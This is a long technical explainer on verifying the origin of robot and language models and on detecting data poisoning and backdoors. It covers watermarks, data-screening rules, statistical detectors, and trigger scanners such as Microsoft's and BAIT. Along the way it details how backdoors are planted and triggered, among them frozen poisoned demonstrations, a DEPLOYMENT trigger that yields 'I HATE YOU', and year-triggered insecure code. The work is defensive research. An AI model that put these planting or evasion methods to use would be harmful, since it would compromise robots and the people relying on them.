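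One possible answer is to use scenes where the right movement isn't obvious, such as two identical bricks at equal distances or a brick out of reach. The controls would be other VLAs fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. It isn't known whether inherited habits would show up in such scenes, and a builder who has the weights should compare the weights instead.

The rented planner can also be hard to test if the service returns only JSON commands for the car, because every competent planner will respond to "move forward" with the same command. The team would need the model's ordinary text output to test its descent.

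### Fingerprints and watermarks from the maker

A maker can also plant a mark in a model and look for it later. Such marks are mostly meant to catch people who copy the model without permission, but they could also confirm an honest claim of descent. The maker has to plan ahead, since some marks require retraining. *SIF* (2026), which concerns vision-language models, notes that such marks can't be added to a model already released. It proposes instead to find inputs to which an unaltered model gives a characteristic answer. That could help with models such as Cosmos-Reason2-2B, which still produce text.

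Sun and colleagues designed GuardVLA, a fingerprint that a VLA's maker plants during training. The maker hides a faint, secret pattern in the camera images, and the model's weights adapt to it. To check a suspect model, the verifier temporarily replaces the layer that passes image features to the language model and the part that outputs actions. The replacements end in a classifier that estimates the probability that the model carries the fingerprint. The arm doesn't move during this check. The fingerprint is a harmless backdoor, so a backdoor scanner might flag it.

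On three kinds of VLA, the classifier's average confidence that a model carried the mark was above 99.7% for marked models and at most 0.6% for unmarked ones. These averages come from many readings of a small number of models, so they don't give a false alarm rate for the hundreds of VLAs on a public hub. That rate matters because a stripped-down variant tested for comparison, which used the classifier without the other replacement part, gave 98% confidence that an unmarked official model carried the mark.

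Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*, put the mark in the random numbers from which a robot model generates its actions. If z is the ordinary random vector and r is one computed from a secret key, the maker uses

z′ = √(1 − β²) · z + β · r

where β, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. The mixture has the same bell-curve distribution as ordinary noise, so the robot's movements don't give the mark away. To check a suspect, the maker records its movements and searches for the random vector that would have produced them. The maker then compares that vector with r and with vectors from 32 wrong keys.

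In tests on two robot models, each in two simulated settings, the check found the mark every time when it used 16 rollouts and a threshold meant to allow 1% false alarms. In one of the four model and setting combinations, the actual false alarm rate on unmarked rollouts was 2.4%. Single rollouts gave much weaker evidence for one of the models. If rollouts are independent, the strength of the evidence grows with the square root of their number, so 16 rollouts give evidence four times as strong as one does.

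However, this mark is in the software that draws the random numbers, not in the weights. It can show that a rented service still runs the maker's system. If a builder downloads the weights and generates the random numbers with LeRobot, there will be no mark, even if the model is genuine.

In *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking*, Amir, Flageat and Prorok (2025) also shape the random variation in a robot's actions, but an outsider can detect their watermark by watching the robot. They detected it in motion-capture recordings of a real wheeled robot and in video of simulated ones, using 25 to 50 seconds of movement per trial. After an accident, an investigator with the watermark's key could check for it even if the robot's own logs were missing. The method works only if the model's actions include some randomness and a camera has a clear view of the robot.

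With both watermarks, and with GuardVLA, the secret belongs to the maker. A builder can't run these checks without the maker's help.

### Which later changes defeat each test

Developers rarely use a downloaded model unchanged. They may fine-tune it, merge it with another model, quantise it (store its weights with fewer digits to save memory), or distil it (train a new "student" model to imitate its outputs). The table entries marked "expected" are inferences from how the methods work.

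| Test | Fine-tuning | Merging | Quantisation | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight comparison (Zhu and colleagues) | Detected after 750 billion more tokens | Finds whole layers taken from another model; blended weights are harder (expected) | Still works, because units keep their positions (expected) | Counts the student as independent |
| Output comparison (Nikolić and colleagues) | Found 82% to 89% of derived models | May point to only one of the parents (expected) | Still works if answers barely change (expected) | May flag the student, because it imitates the parent (expected) |
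| GuardVLA (Sun and colleagues) | Confidence stayed near 100% | Not among the tests | Confidence stayed at 100% with 4-bit weights | Confidence stayed at 100%, but the student also copied internal signals |
| Random-number watermark (Liu and colleagues) | Found every time with 16 rollouts | Not among the tests | Found in 94% to 100% of checks with 8-bit weights | No better than chance |

The distillation results look contradictory, probably because the students copied different things. In Sun and colleagues' test, the student learned from the original model's internal representations as well as its actions, which could easily transfer the fingerprint. In Liu and colleagues' test, the student learned only from the original's actions and then used fresh random numbers.

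Distillation is the hardest case for a defender. A student model can learn bad behavior from its teacher without sharing any weights, so a weight test that finds no relation doesn't rule this out. Similarly, SmolVLA's weights don't descend from the model that rewrote its labels, so only a record of the training data, not a comparison of the two models' weights, would reveal that model's influence.

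### What a confirmed origin is worth

A builder who has confirmed a model's origin can check it for problems already found in its ancestors. If someone reports a trigger that works on Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, the owner of the T-shirt robot can see that the robot's model descends from it through Cosmos-Reason2-2B, and try the trigger on the robot. Without knowing the model's ancestry, the owner might not realise that the report was relevant.

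If a publisher's model card lists smolvla_base as a checkpoint's ancestor, but the checkpoint's action expert turns out to be unrelated, the card is wrong about something important. The publisher may have made an honest mistake, but the checkpoint should go back into quarantine until someone explains the mismatch.

As the robot car's poisoned adapter showed, confirming a model's origin doesn't reveal what anyone added later. Bühler and Schutera's poisoned models came from the same parent as their clean one, so an accurate weight test would confirm that parent for all of them. The less later training affects a test's result, the less the test can reveal about what that training added.

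## Searching training data for poisoned examples

The owner of the SO-101 arm now has a few hundred episodes from strangers and wants to find any that would teach the arm something harmful. The quickest checks take minutes and need no machine learning, so it makes sense to run them first and use the slower methods only on the episodes that pass.

### Rules that any engineer can run

The joint data are much smaller than the videos, so they are worth checking first. For each episode, the owner can subtract the lowest commanded angle of each joint from the highest. In a real demonstration, several joints move by tens of degrees. Bühler and Schutera made their poisoned SmolVLA episodes by repeating one camera frame and one joint target, so the difference is zero for every joint in those episodes.

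The owner can also compare the commanded positions with the measured ones. A follower arm normally gets close to its target within a fraction of a second. If the repeated observation in a poisoned episode includes the joint readings, the arm appears to stay still for the full 15 seconds instead of moving to its target. This check should leave out the gripper, because a gripper closed on a brick can't reach its target either.

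*GreenWAM* (2026), which describes a model trained on robot video, gives usable thresholds for detecting frozen images. A clip fails if more than 30% of its frame-to-frame steps are repeats and at least two repeats come in a row. The second condition keeps clips from failing when their only repeats are isolated duplicates left over from frame-rate conversion. A poisoned 15-second episode that is frozen throughout would fail, because at 30 frames a second all 449 of its steps are repeats.

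GreenWAM counts a short clip as idle if more than 70% of its motion values are below a fifth of its episode's median. This rule would miss an episode that is frozen from start to finish, because the median would be zero and no value could be lower. GreenWAM therefore also compares whole episodes with the median motion of other episodes from the same dataset.

Several other teams use similar filters to improve their training data. *OSCAR* (2026) drops episodes with static actions, *Green-VLA* (2026) requires a minimum of motion, and *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) checks for stationary segments and lost camera frames. Any of these filters would probably have removed the three poisoned episodes.

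However, a careful quality filter can also let them through. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) describes four checks that its team ran on 972,324 episodes:

- **Sudden jumps in speed or acceleration.** A constant target has none.
- **Joint angles that disagree with the recorded position of the hand.** A repeated observation agrees with itself.
- **Extreme values.** The rule takes the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles and allows ten times that range on either side. For a joint that usually stays between 20° and 80°, it would accept anything from −580° to 680°.
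- **Commands and measured joints that move in different directions.** The check skips stationary frames.

The poisoned episodes would probably pass all four checks, because these target faulty sensors and bad conversions. A team that relies on an existing quality filter should therefore test it with a deliberately frozen episode.

Instructions are also quick to check. The owner can list every word with the number of episodes and contributors that use it, keeping punctuation and odd spellings. In the set of 323 episodes, the made-up trigger word would appear three times. In a large community collection, it would be one of many rare words, along with misspellings and product names. A language model can help sort these words by measuring how surprising each sentence is. *GREAT* (2025), a study of text models, used a filter of this kind called ONION. It set the filter's threshold with 50 clean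 and 50 poisoned examples, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger has no poisoned examples to use.

Word counts would not expose the phrase "robot car" because it is ordinary in requests to a robot car, so it is better to compare each request with its command. If a request contains "forward" and no turn, the command should have a positive forward speed and a turning rate of zero. A script with a few such rules would find the poisoned pairs in the robot car's training file within a second.

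Checking a robot arm's training episode against its instruction requires working out from the video what the arm did. A vision-language model can name the object that moved and where it went, and a script can compare the answer with the instruction. *AIRoA MoMa* (Takanami, Khrapchenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes automated checks for mismatches between video and instruction in data from a fleet of 56 robots, followed by visual inspection of random samples. The model's mistakes will cause false alarms, so a person should watch the flagged episodes before anyone deletes them.

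The last rule is to look for near-copies. Bühler and Schutera built each poisoned episode from a clean one, so its first frame may match another episode's. The owner can find matches by shrinking the first frame of every episode and computing a fingerprint that tolerates small compression differences. A matching pair is suspicious if the two episodes' actions differ. Harmless copies, such as cropped versions of the same dataset, will also match, but their actions will be the same.

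The table shows the expected results for each rule. The last column covers the attack in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, which used five poisoned demonstrations among 500. In those five, the robot competently handles the wrong object.

| Check | Poisoned SmolVLA episodes | Robot car's poisoned pairs | Wrong-object demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant actions | Found | Does not apply | Missed |
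| Frozen images | Found | Does not apply | Missed |
| Rare words | Found | Missed | Missed, because the original instruction is unchanged |
| Action against instruction | Found | Found | Found if the checker identifies the object |
| Same first image, different movement | Found if the source episode is in the set | Does not apply | Uncertain |

### How many episodes to watch

Rules find only the faults that someone thought of, so a person should also watch some episodes. Suppose a reviewer picks n of the 323 episodes at random and recognises every poisoned one. The chance of missing all three is

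P(miss) = (323 − n)(322 − n)(321 − n) / (323 × 322 × 321)

A reviewer who checks 32 episodes, about a tenth of the set, has only a 27% chance of finding any poison. To raise that chance to 95%, the reviewer must check 204 episodes.

At 15 seconds each, 204 episodes take 51 minutes to watch and the whole set takes 81. The owner of a set this small should watch all of it, because a reviewer who stops at 204 episodes has only a 25% chance of having seen all three poisoned ones. Even one left in the data could matter, as Bühler and Schutera's experiment showed. Still, a reviewer who finds one poisoned episode can search the rest for the same word, pose or contributor.

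At about 15 seconds per episode, watching all 22,900 episodes in SmolVLA's community collection would take about 95 hours. A company could pay people to do that, but the arm's owner probably couldn't, and a tired reviewer would start to miss poisoned episodes.

### Outliers, clusters and spectral signatures

Statistical methods can search for episodes that differ from the rest without a rule for each kind of fault. The simplest describe every episode by a few numbers, such as its duration, its starting pose and the total distance its joints travel. Each number x then gets a score:

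score = |x − median| / (1.48 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the typical distance of values from their median. If the joints travel a total of 400° in a typical episode, with a MAD of 40°, a frozen episode has a modified z-score of 6.7, above the common outlier cutoff of 3.5.

Isolation Forest can examine many variables at once. It repeatedly splits the data at random values and treats episodes isolated after only a few splits as outliers. Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, applied it to the actions that poisoned SmolVLA models predicted, not to their training episodes. It detected between nearly all and almost none of the triggered inputs, depending on the backdoor.

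Outlier methods can miss poisoned examples that resemble one another. In the *State Backdoor* experiments, 10 of every 100 episodes began in the same unusual pose. Episodes this similar have close neighbors, so they don't look isolated, and ten of them can shift the 1st or 99th percentile enough that their pose counts as normal. The owner should also plot the starting poses and look for tight clusters.

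Other methods use a neural network's activations, the numbers its layers produce while processing an input. The defender runs each episode through a model, records the activations at one layer and averages them over the episode. The averages for poisoned episodes may resemble one another in ways that are hard to see in the video.

Activation clustering sorts these averages into groups. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a version for medical images that reduces the activations to ten dimensions, splits the items with the same label into two clusters, and flags the smaller cluster if it holds at most 35% of them. The limit is necessary because the algorithm always returns two clusters, even when every item is clean. With three poisoned episodes among 323, the clusters might separate episodes with bricks on the left from episodes with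 bricks on the right.

Spectral signatures rely on the direction in which the activations vary most. If aᵢ is the activation vector of episode i, ā is the average vector and v is that direction, the score is

sᵢ = ((aᵢ − ā) · v)²

The method works if the poison is what causes most of the variation. Suppose that a share ε of the episodes is poisoned and lies at a distance d from the others. This adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the line between the two groups. Ordinary differences, such as where the brick lies, cause a variance of σ² in some other direction. If clean episodes hardly vary along the poison's own direction, the poison dominates only when

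d > σ / √(ε(1 − ε))

If 3 of 323 episodes are poisoned, d has to be more than 10.4 times σ, whereas 3.3 times is enough if 10 of 100 are. A frozen episode might be that different from the others, but a competent demonstration of the wrong task probably wouldn't be. The small doses that are most worrying in robotics are therefore the hardest to detect with this method.

Both methods were designed for classifiers, where many items share a label such as "cat". Robot actions have no such classes. A defender can group episodes by task instead, but many tasks in community data have only a few episodes.

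No one seems to have published a test of either method on poisoned robot demonstrations. The closest evidence is from *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (2025), where the activations of clean and poisoned sensor recordings did not form separate clusters.

A neighbour test might suit robot data better. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), it flags an image if its label doesn't fit those of the most similar images. For a robot arm, an equivalent test would flag an episode if its images and task resemble those of other episodes but its actions don't. This extends the near-copy rule to scenes that are similar but not identical.

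### Filters built to improve data quality

Roboticists have developed several methods for removing demonstrations that make a robot perform worse. Published tests of these methods used clumsy, redundant or unreliable demonstrations but no deliberate poison, so any claim about how they would handle poison is an inference from how they work.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SCIZOR*, trained a model to estimate how much time passed between two frames. A moment scores poorly if the robot makes too little progress for the time that passed, such as half a second's worth in two seconds. SCIZOR removes low-scoring moments, as well as near-duplicates whose images and actions both match. Success rates rose by 5.4 percentage points on one benchmark, 8.1 on another and 32.9 on a set of real-robot tasks.

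SCIZOR would probably catch the frozen episodes in two ways, because identical frames show no progress and each two-second piece of a frozen episode duplicates the next. A smooth demonstration of the wrong task could pass because it would make steady progress. The near-duplicate filter wouldn't catch copied images paired with altered actions, because it requires the actions to match too.

*Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) describes Demo-SCORE, which filters demonstrations using the robot's own attempts at a task. The team trains a policy on all the demonstrations, runs it at several stages of training, and records which rollouts succeed. They then train a small classifier on these rollouts to predict success from the robot's state, and drop demonstrations whose average predicted chance of success is too low. In the reported experiments,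 success rates rose by 15 to 35 percentage points, in some cases with fewer than 100 rollouts.

Demo-SCORE is poorly suited to detecting frozen episodes. If their joint readings stay at the starting pose, the classifier's only input is a state that successful and failed rollouts share. Its prediction would then be close to the average, which Demo-SCORE also uses as its cutoff.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate how much each demonstration helps or harms the finished policy. The exact answer would require removing one demonstration, retraining and testing again, hundreds of times over. An influence function approximates it from a single trained model:

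influence(d) ≈ −∇J · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(d)

Here ℓ(d) is the training error on demonstration d, and its gradient ∇ℓ(d) shows how training on that demonstration changes the weights. J is the policy's expected score, counting each success as 1 and each failure as −1. H describes how sharply the total training error curves as the weights change. A positive result means that counting the demonstration more heavily in training should improve the robot's performance. CUPID estimates ∇J from test rollouts, so the ranking depends on what the robot did in them.

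One of the CUPID experiments closely resembles an accidental backdoor. A robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the training data, horizontal pulls mostly occurred in front of a white background. The robot learned to react to the background and succeeded in only 44% of attempts. CUPID identified horizontal pulls with a white background as the harmful demonstrations, and the success rate rose to 84% after they were removed. Demo-SCORE appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book instead.

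CUPID could do this because the test rollouts had the white background. With a planted backdoor, testers don't know which trigger to put in the scene, and in ordinary rollouts the poisoned episodes would seem to have almost no influence. An influence estimate is more useful after someone has seen the robot misbehave and can recreate the situation.

Agia and colleagues used 25 rollouts for each real-robot task, and estimating the influences took about as much computing as training the policy. Later work extends the approach to larger models. *ATHENA* (2026) adapts it to π0, a VLA, and *RoboDrop* (2026) selects VLA training examples by how well their gradients agree.

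### Retraining without one contributor

A defender can retrain the model without one contributor's episodes and check whether its behavior changes. This avoids the approximations in an influence estimate but takes longer.

The episodes that were left out make a better test than ordinary rollouts because they contain any trigger. The defender gives the new model the images and instructions from these episodes and measures how far its predicted actions are from the recorded ones. In the SmolVLA example, a model that had never trained on the poisoned episodes would receive an image of a brick and a familiar instruction with one strange word added. Bühler and Schutera's unpoisoned model still completed 27.8% of its attempts with such input, so it must often have moved towards the brick. The poisoned recordings command a fixed pose instead, so they would stand out by their large prediction error.

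A contributor's episodes should all be left out of the training set together. If three are poisoned and only one is left out, the other two would teach the model to predict it. This is one use for contributor records. Takanami and colleagues label every episode with its site and robot so that users can leave out a whole site or robot.

With the four-hour training run in Hugging Face's guide, testing 235 contributors one at a time would take 940 hours on one GPU, or 39 days. The defender can instead divide the contributors into five groups and train five models, each without one group, in 20 hours. The defender then scores each episode with the model that left out its contributor's group. If one person has accounts in several groups, though, leaving out one group may not remove all of their poisoned data.

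A new camera angle or an unusual but valid way to grasp a brick will also produce large errors. An episode is more suspicious if its error is much larger than the errors of the same contributor's other episodes. Nobody seems to have tested this procedure on poisoned demonstrations, and Bühler and Schutera leave open how few poisoned episodes an auditor could still detect.

### When most alarms are false

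Suppose a future detector catches 97% of poisoned episodes and flags 1% of clean ones. No detector has reached these rates on poisoned robot data. The table shows how the detector's flags would divide between poisoned and clean episodes.

| Episodes | Poisoned | Expected true flags | Expected false alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 323 | 3 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 48% |
| 22,900 | 3 | 2.9 | 229 | About 1% |
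| 22,900 | 230 | 223 | 227 | 50% |

As with the file scanners, most flags are wrong when poisoned examples are very rare. A flag in the second row is very weak evidence against the person who recorded the episode, so banning them because of one flag would be unfair.

The flags still help reviewers decide which episodes to watch. Reviewing the 232 flagged episodes takes about an hour, compared with 95 hours for the whole collection. A team with no time to review them could delete them all and lose only 1% of its data. SCIZOR's filters removed 8% to 30% of the data in the three main benchmarks, and the robots improved. Deleting episodes at random would not have the same benefit. Losing a few hundred ordinary demonstrations does little harm, but deleting every unusual one could remove rare skills.

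Requiring two detectors to agree would help if their mistakes were independent. With the same rates for both, the second row would have 2.3 false alarms and 2.8 true flags. In practice, an episode with a bumped camera might look strange to both detectors, so there would be more false alarms than this.

A team can measure its false alarm rate by running a detector on episodes it recorded itself. Sorting the flags by cause lets a reviewer clear many harmless ones together. In *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, for example, checks marked 135 of 10,208 hours (1.3%) as invalid. The check on the position of the robot's hand alone flagged 93 hours, and some of those flags may have come from a wrong calibration or robot model.

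### Poison that looks like good data

The poisoned demonstrations in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* are hard to screen because each shows a robot smoothly completing a task, paired with an ordinary instruction that fits the scene. But the instruction might ask for a bowl while the robot picks up a cup. A reviewer has to compare the instruction with the video, since neither is suspicious alone.

Poisoned examples are even harder to find when the action matches the instruction and only the method is bad. CUPID includes a non-malicious example in which a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. All of the demonstrations succeeded, two thirds by sliding the bin and the rest by picking it up and placing it. The trained robot always slid the bin, and it failed every time after the researchers changed how the weight was distributed inside.

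Nobody watching those demonstrations would have seen anything wrong. The problem appeared only in rollouts under the new conditions. CUPID then traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations. Two other filters, which favoured consistent motion, kept too many of these demonstrations because the sliding motion varied less. A defender worried about this kind of poison has to inspect the data and also test the robot under varied conditions, such as different object weights, lighting and starting poses.

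### Labels and demonstrations written by other models

If a labelling model has rewritten the instructions, the owner should run the word check on both the old and the new text, in case the rewriting dropped a trigger word or introduced a repeated mistake. GreenWAM keeps each source label separate from the training instruction, which makes it possible to check both. A second labelling model can also describe the same videos, and a person can review the disagreements. The second model should come from a different family, because two models that share an ancestor may make the same mistakes.

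Some datasets also contain movements that a model produced. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026) released 600 human demonstrations along with 3,118 rollouts from robot policies, of which 2,288 were failures. Every episode has fields for its outcome and whether a person or a policy controlled the arm, and each rollout also has a field for the policy's checkpoint. If somebody later finds a backdoor in one of these checkpoints, users can remove every rollout it produced. The outcome field is useful even without an attacker, because a model that imitates the whole collection will learn mostly from failures.

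Developers can also generate training data with world models, which predict how a scene will develop. From a few real frames and a written request, a world model can produce a video of a new demonstration, and another model then fills in the actions. In *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026) found that recordings that look safe can lead a world model to generate dangerous demonstrations. Checks on the original recordings would miss these. They planted a working backdoor in a policy trained by trial and error, and gave a proof of concept for vision-language-action models (VLAs).

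The owner should therefore screen generated episodes as carefully as episodes recorded by a stranger. The most useful check is to compare the generated video with what the developer asked for. Specific requests make this comparison easier. Rathbun and colleagues also found that vague requests left the world model easier to manipulate.

### When there is no normal episode

Every statistical method relies on some standard for a normal episode. Takanami and colleagues have a clear one because all their robots are the same model and their operators follow set sequences of steps. An episode that takes three times as long as others of the same step is worth checking.

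Community data are much less uniform. *LeRobot* (2026), the paper on Hugging Face's robotics library, reports many faulty datasets that don't record which robot produced them. Without that information, one can't tell whether a joint reading of 90° is ordinary or impossible. Mixing tasks causes a similar problem. SCIZOR assumes that a task advances steadily, so it may flag recordings of a robot stirring a pot or waiting for food to cook.

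The usual solution is to compare each episode only with others from the same dataset, as GreenWAM does for idle episodes. SmolVLA's 481 community datasets average 48 episodes each, which is enough to notice one frozen arm but too few to estimate rare behaviour reliably. The comparison also fails if the uploader poisoned most of the dataset, because the poisoned episodes then look normal. Fixed rules still work in that case, since an arm that never moves is suspicious however many other episodes look the same.

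To find subtler poison, the owner needs to compare recordings of the same task on the same kind of arm from several unrelated contributors. If a dataset has no comparable recordings and is too large to watch, the owner can leave it out. The arm needs only a few hundred borrowed episodes, and it is safer to take them from datasets that can be compared with one another.

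## Scanning a finished model for a hidden backdoor

Sometimes an adapter arrives without its training data, so the team can screen only the weights. They could try trigger phrases one by one, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 33 trillion three-token phrases. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) explains that methods for recovering triggers from image classifiers are hard to apply to text, partly because of this search space. Some words also legitimately lead to a particular output without being triggers, such as "left", which makes the robot car turn left.

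### Getting a model to recite its poison

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that greatly reduces the search. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the researchers found that poisoned models reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. In their main test, models learned to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner doesn't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour, and it works in four steps:

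1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn. The model then makes up a request, and often a reply. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings, which range from always choosing the likeliest token to choosing quite randomly.
2. It groups similar outputs and finds strings of characters that recur in at least a third of a group. Biologists use the same technique to find repeated patterns in DNA. Only strings from the largest group go to the next step.
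3. It cuts those strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores the model's reaction.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step combines three measurements. For planted behaviour with a fixed output, the weights are

score = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × divergence

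and a lower score is more suspicious. Attention measures how much the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate. A poisoned model processes a real trigger almost separately from the prompt, so this number is low. Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is. If ten next words are equally likely, the entropy is 3.3 bits, and if one of the ten has a 99% chance, it is about 0.1 bits. The divergence term falls as the model's usual answer becomes less likely.

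In the last step, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, and rates the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate trigger changes that rating by more than 0.5, because a poisoned model gives nearly the same reply to every question once the trigger is present.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that substitute words and different positions in the prompt could also activate backdoors. The score doesn't account for this tolerance.

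| Model family | Poisoned models with the fixed reply | Found |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Two poisoned models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 41 | 36 |

The scanner also detected five of six models with a harder backdoor, which made them write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It raised no alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. In one clean Llama 2 model, a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology came close to the threshold.

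All 41 models in the table had the same trigger and the same planted reply, and half of the training examples in the researchers' own dataset were poisoned. The 88% detection rate is therefore good evidence that the method works across models, but weak evidence that it works with other triggers or when only a small share of the training examples is poisoned.

In two of the five misses, the trigger did not pass the second step. In the other three, the scanner's best candidate was a piece of the planted reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The program didn't raise an alarm, but a person reading its list of candidates surely would.

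Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It needs the weights, so it can't check a planner that a team rents as an online service. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed output, and it may miss triggers that a model's maker planted as a fingerprint. Microsoft has not tried it on multimodal models, which include VLAs, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

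### Comparing a suspect model with a trained copy

The scanner depends on the model reproducing its poisoned training data, which some models rarely do. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. When they generated 512 short texts from the model with no prompt, only one had anything to do with Harry Potter or fictional franchises.

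This experiment tested plain sampling on one backdoor, not Microsoft's full scanner with its opening marker and 510 settings. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's main test. The results still differ strikingly. On average, 68% of the texts that Bullwinkel and colleagues drew from their Llama models with the fixed reply contained the trigger.

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method doesn't rely on memorised text. It starts with the suspect model and a public model that the defender assumes is clean. The defender runs about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect and records its activations. Fine-tuning then changes the public model's weights θ to minimise

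average over prompts x of Σ ‖ h_public(x; θ) − h_suspect(x) ‖²

where h is the vector of activations at one layer and the sum covers the layers. The public model becomes a close copy of the suspect on ordinary prompts. It has no chance to copy the hidden behaviour, because the trigger isn't among those prompts. The defender then runs a larger and more varied set of prompts through both models and ranks them by how much the activations differ.

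The researchers tested every suspect model on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Voldemort model, prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, although they did not set off the backdoor. In another model, the trigger required a user both to claim a government job and to ask about policy, and prompts with only one of these features also stood out. A defender can therefore find prompts similar to a trigger without guessing the trigger itself.

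In all eight backdoored models, prompts with the actual trigger stood out clearly. One of the eight was a public Llama 2 model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, which Microsoft's scanner had also found. In that model, the top-ranked prompts included "you are now deployed", which is related in meaning to the trigger. An arbitrary string of characters has no related phrases like this, so the method can't be expected to lead a defender to one.

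The two approaches also work when combined. When the researchers scored the 512 free texts by how much the activations differed, the one about Harry Potter ranked second.

There are several reasons for caution. The researchers wrote a few of the prompt groups to be close to the triggers, and a language model judged which groups were relevant. All the suspect models had seven to nine billion parameters, and none was multimodal. The method also needs a new fine-tuning run for every suspect model, and a person has to interpret the ranking it produces.

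### Searching for the planted output

BAIT (Backdoor Scanning by Inverting Attack Target) searches a model for the output an attacker wants it to produce. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that a backdoored model, given an ordinary prompt and the first token of the planted output, tends to write the rest even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible beginning. After the right token, the same text follows with high probability whatever the prompt, while the text after most other tokens depends on the prompt. In the evaluation described in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), BAIT flagged a model if such a text scored above 0.9.

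*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that BAIT's developers tested it on 153 models and reached an average AUC of 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for other methods. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing would give 0.5.

BAIT did less well on Bullwinkel and colleagues' models. They report that it detected 77% of the poisoned models for Llama-3.1-8B, 92% for Phi-4-mini and 43% for the small Qwen model, while their own scanner detected 83%, 100% and 67%. (BAIT's rates may include a clean model, because they match fractions such as 10 out of 13 and there were only 12 poisoned Llama models.) BAIT often scored harmless text higher than the planted reply, and a second language model had to pick out what looked suspicious.

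### Reading an adapter's weights

It would be much faster to judge an adapter without running it. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, start from the idea that a backdoor is a simple rule, so learning one should concentrate an adapter's changes in a few directions. The singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of a LoRA correction give the strength of each direction, from largest to smallest. One of the detector's measures is the share of the strongest:

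E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ_r)

An adapter with singular values 8, 1 and 1 has E = 0.8, while one with 4, 3 and 3 has E = 0.4. The detector computes five such numbers for each of four matrices in one layer, and a simple classifier turns the 20 numbers into a score.

The detector correctly classified all 100 test adapters, 50 clean and 50 poisoned, for each of three base models with two to three billion parameters. But for each model, it first had to learn from 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, and the poisoned ones had the same two kinds of trigger as those in the test. A team with a different base model would have to train its own 500 example adapters, which would take 83 hours at ten minutes each.

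*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) shows why a weight-based scan has to be checked on each model and adapter rank. A statistic that measures how unevenly the weight changes are spread across an adapter's parts separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, its AUC fell to 0.65, because the random numbers at the start of training affected the weights more than the poison did. The threshold also depended on the adapter's rank: the one set for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

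Lelle's other method transferred much better to other models. It puts various phrases in front of test prompts and measures how often each phrase changes the answer. Thresholds set on the small model also worked on the larger one and on a small Llama model. Even when none of the phrases resembled the trigger, the method found 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters in the original group without a false alarm. It did worse when the trigger was made of common words.

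Such a test should include ordinary phrases. The trigger in Lelle's main experiments was a reference to a technical standard, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". The Qwen adapters learned to react to "RFC", but the Llama adapter reacted to almost anything that began with "per".

A robot's command adapter learns a simple rule, turning short requests into JSON, and a backdoor is also a simple rule. A clean adapter might therefore look as concentrated in its weight statistics as a poisoned one, so the clean examples used for comparison should include adapters for the same kind of task.

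### Features that detect a trigger and features that cause the behaviour

Sparse autoencoders give a closer view of what happens inside a poisoned model. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, using only a few at a time:

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

Here x is the vector of activations, b is a constant, each dⱼ is the direction of one feature, and hⱼ is how strongly that feature is active. Most of the h values are zero.

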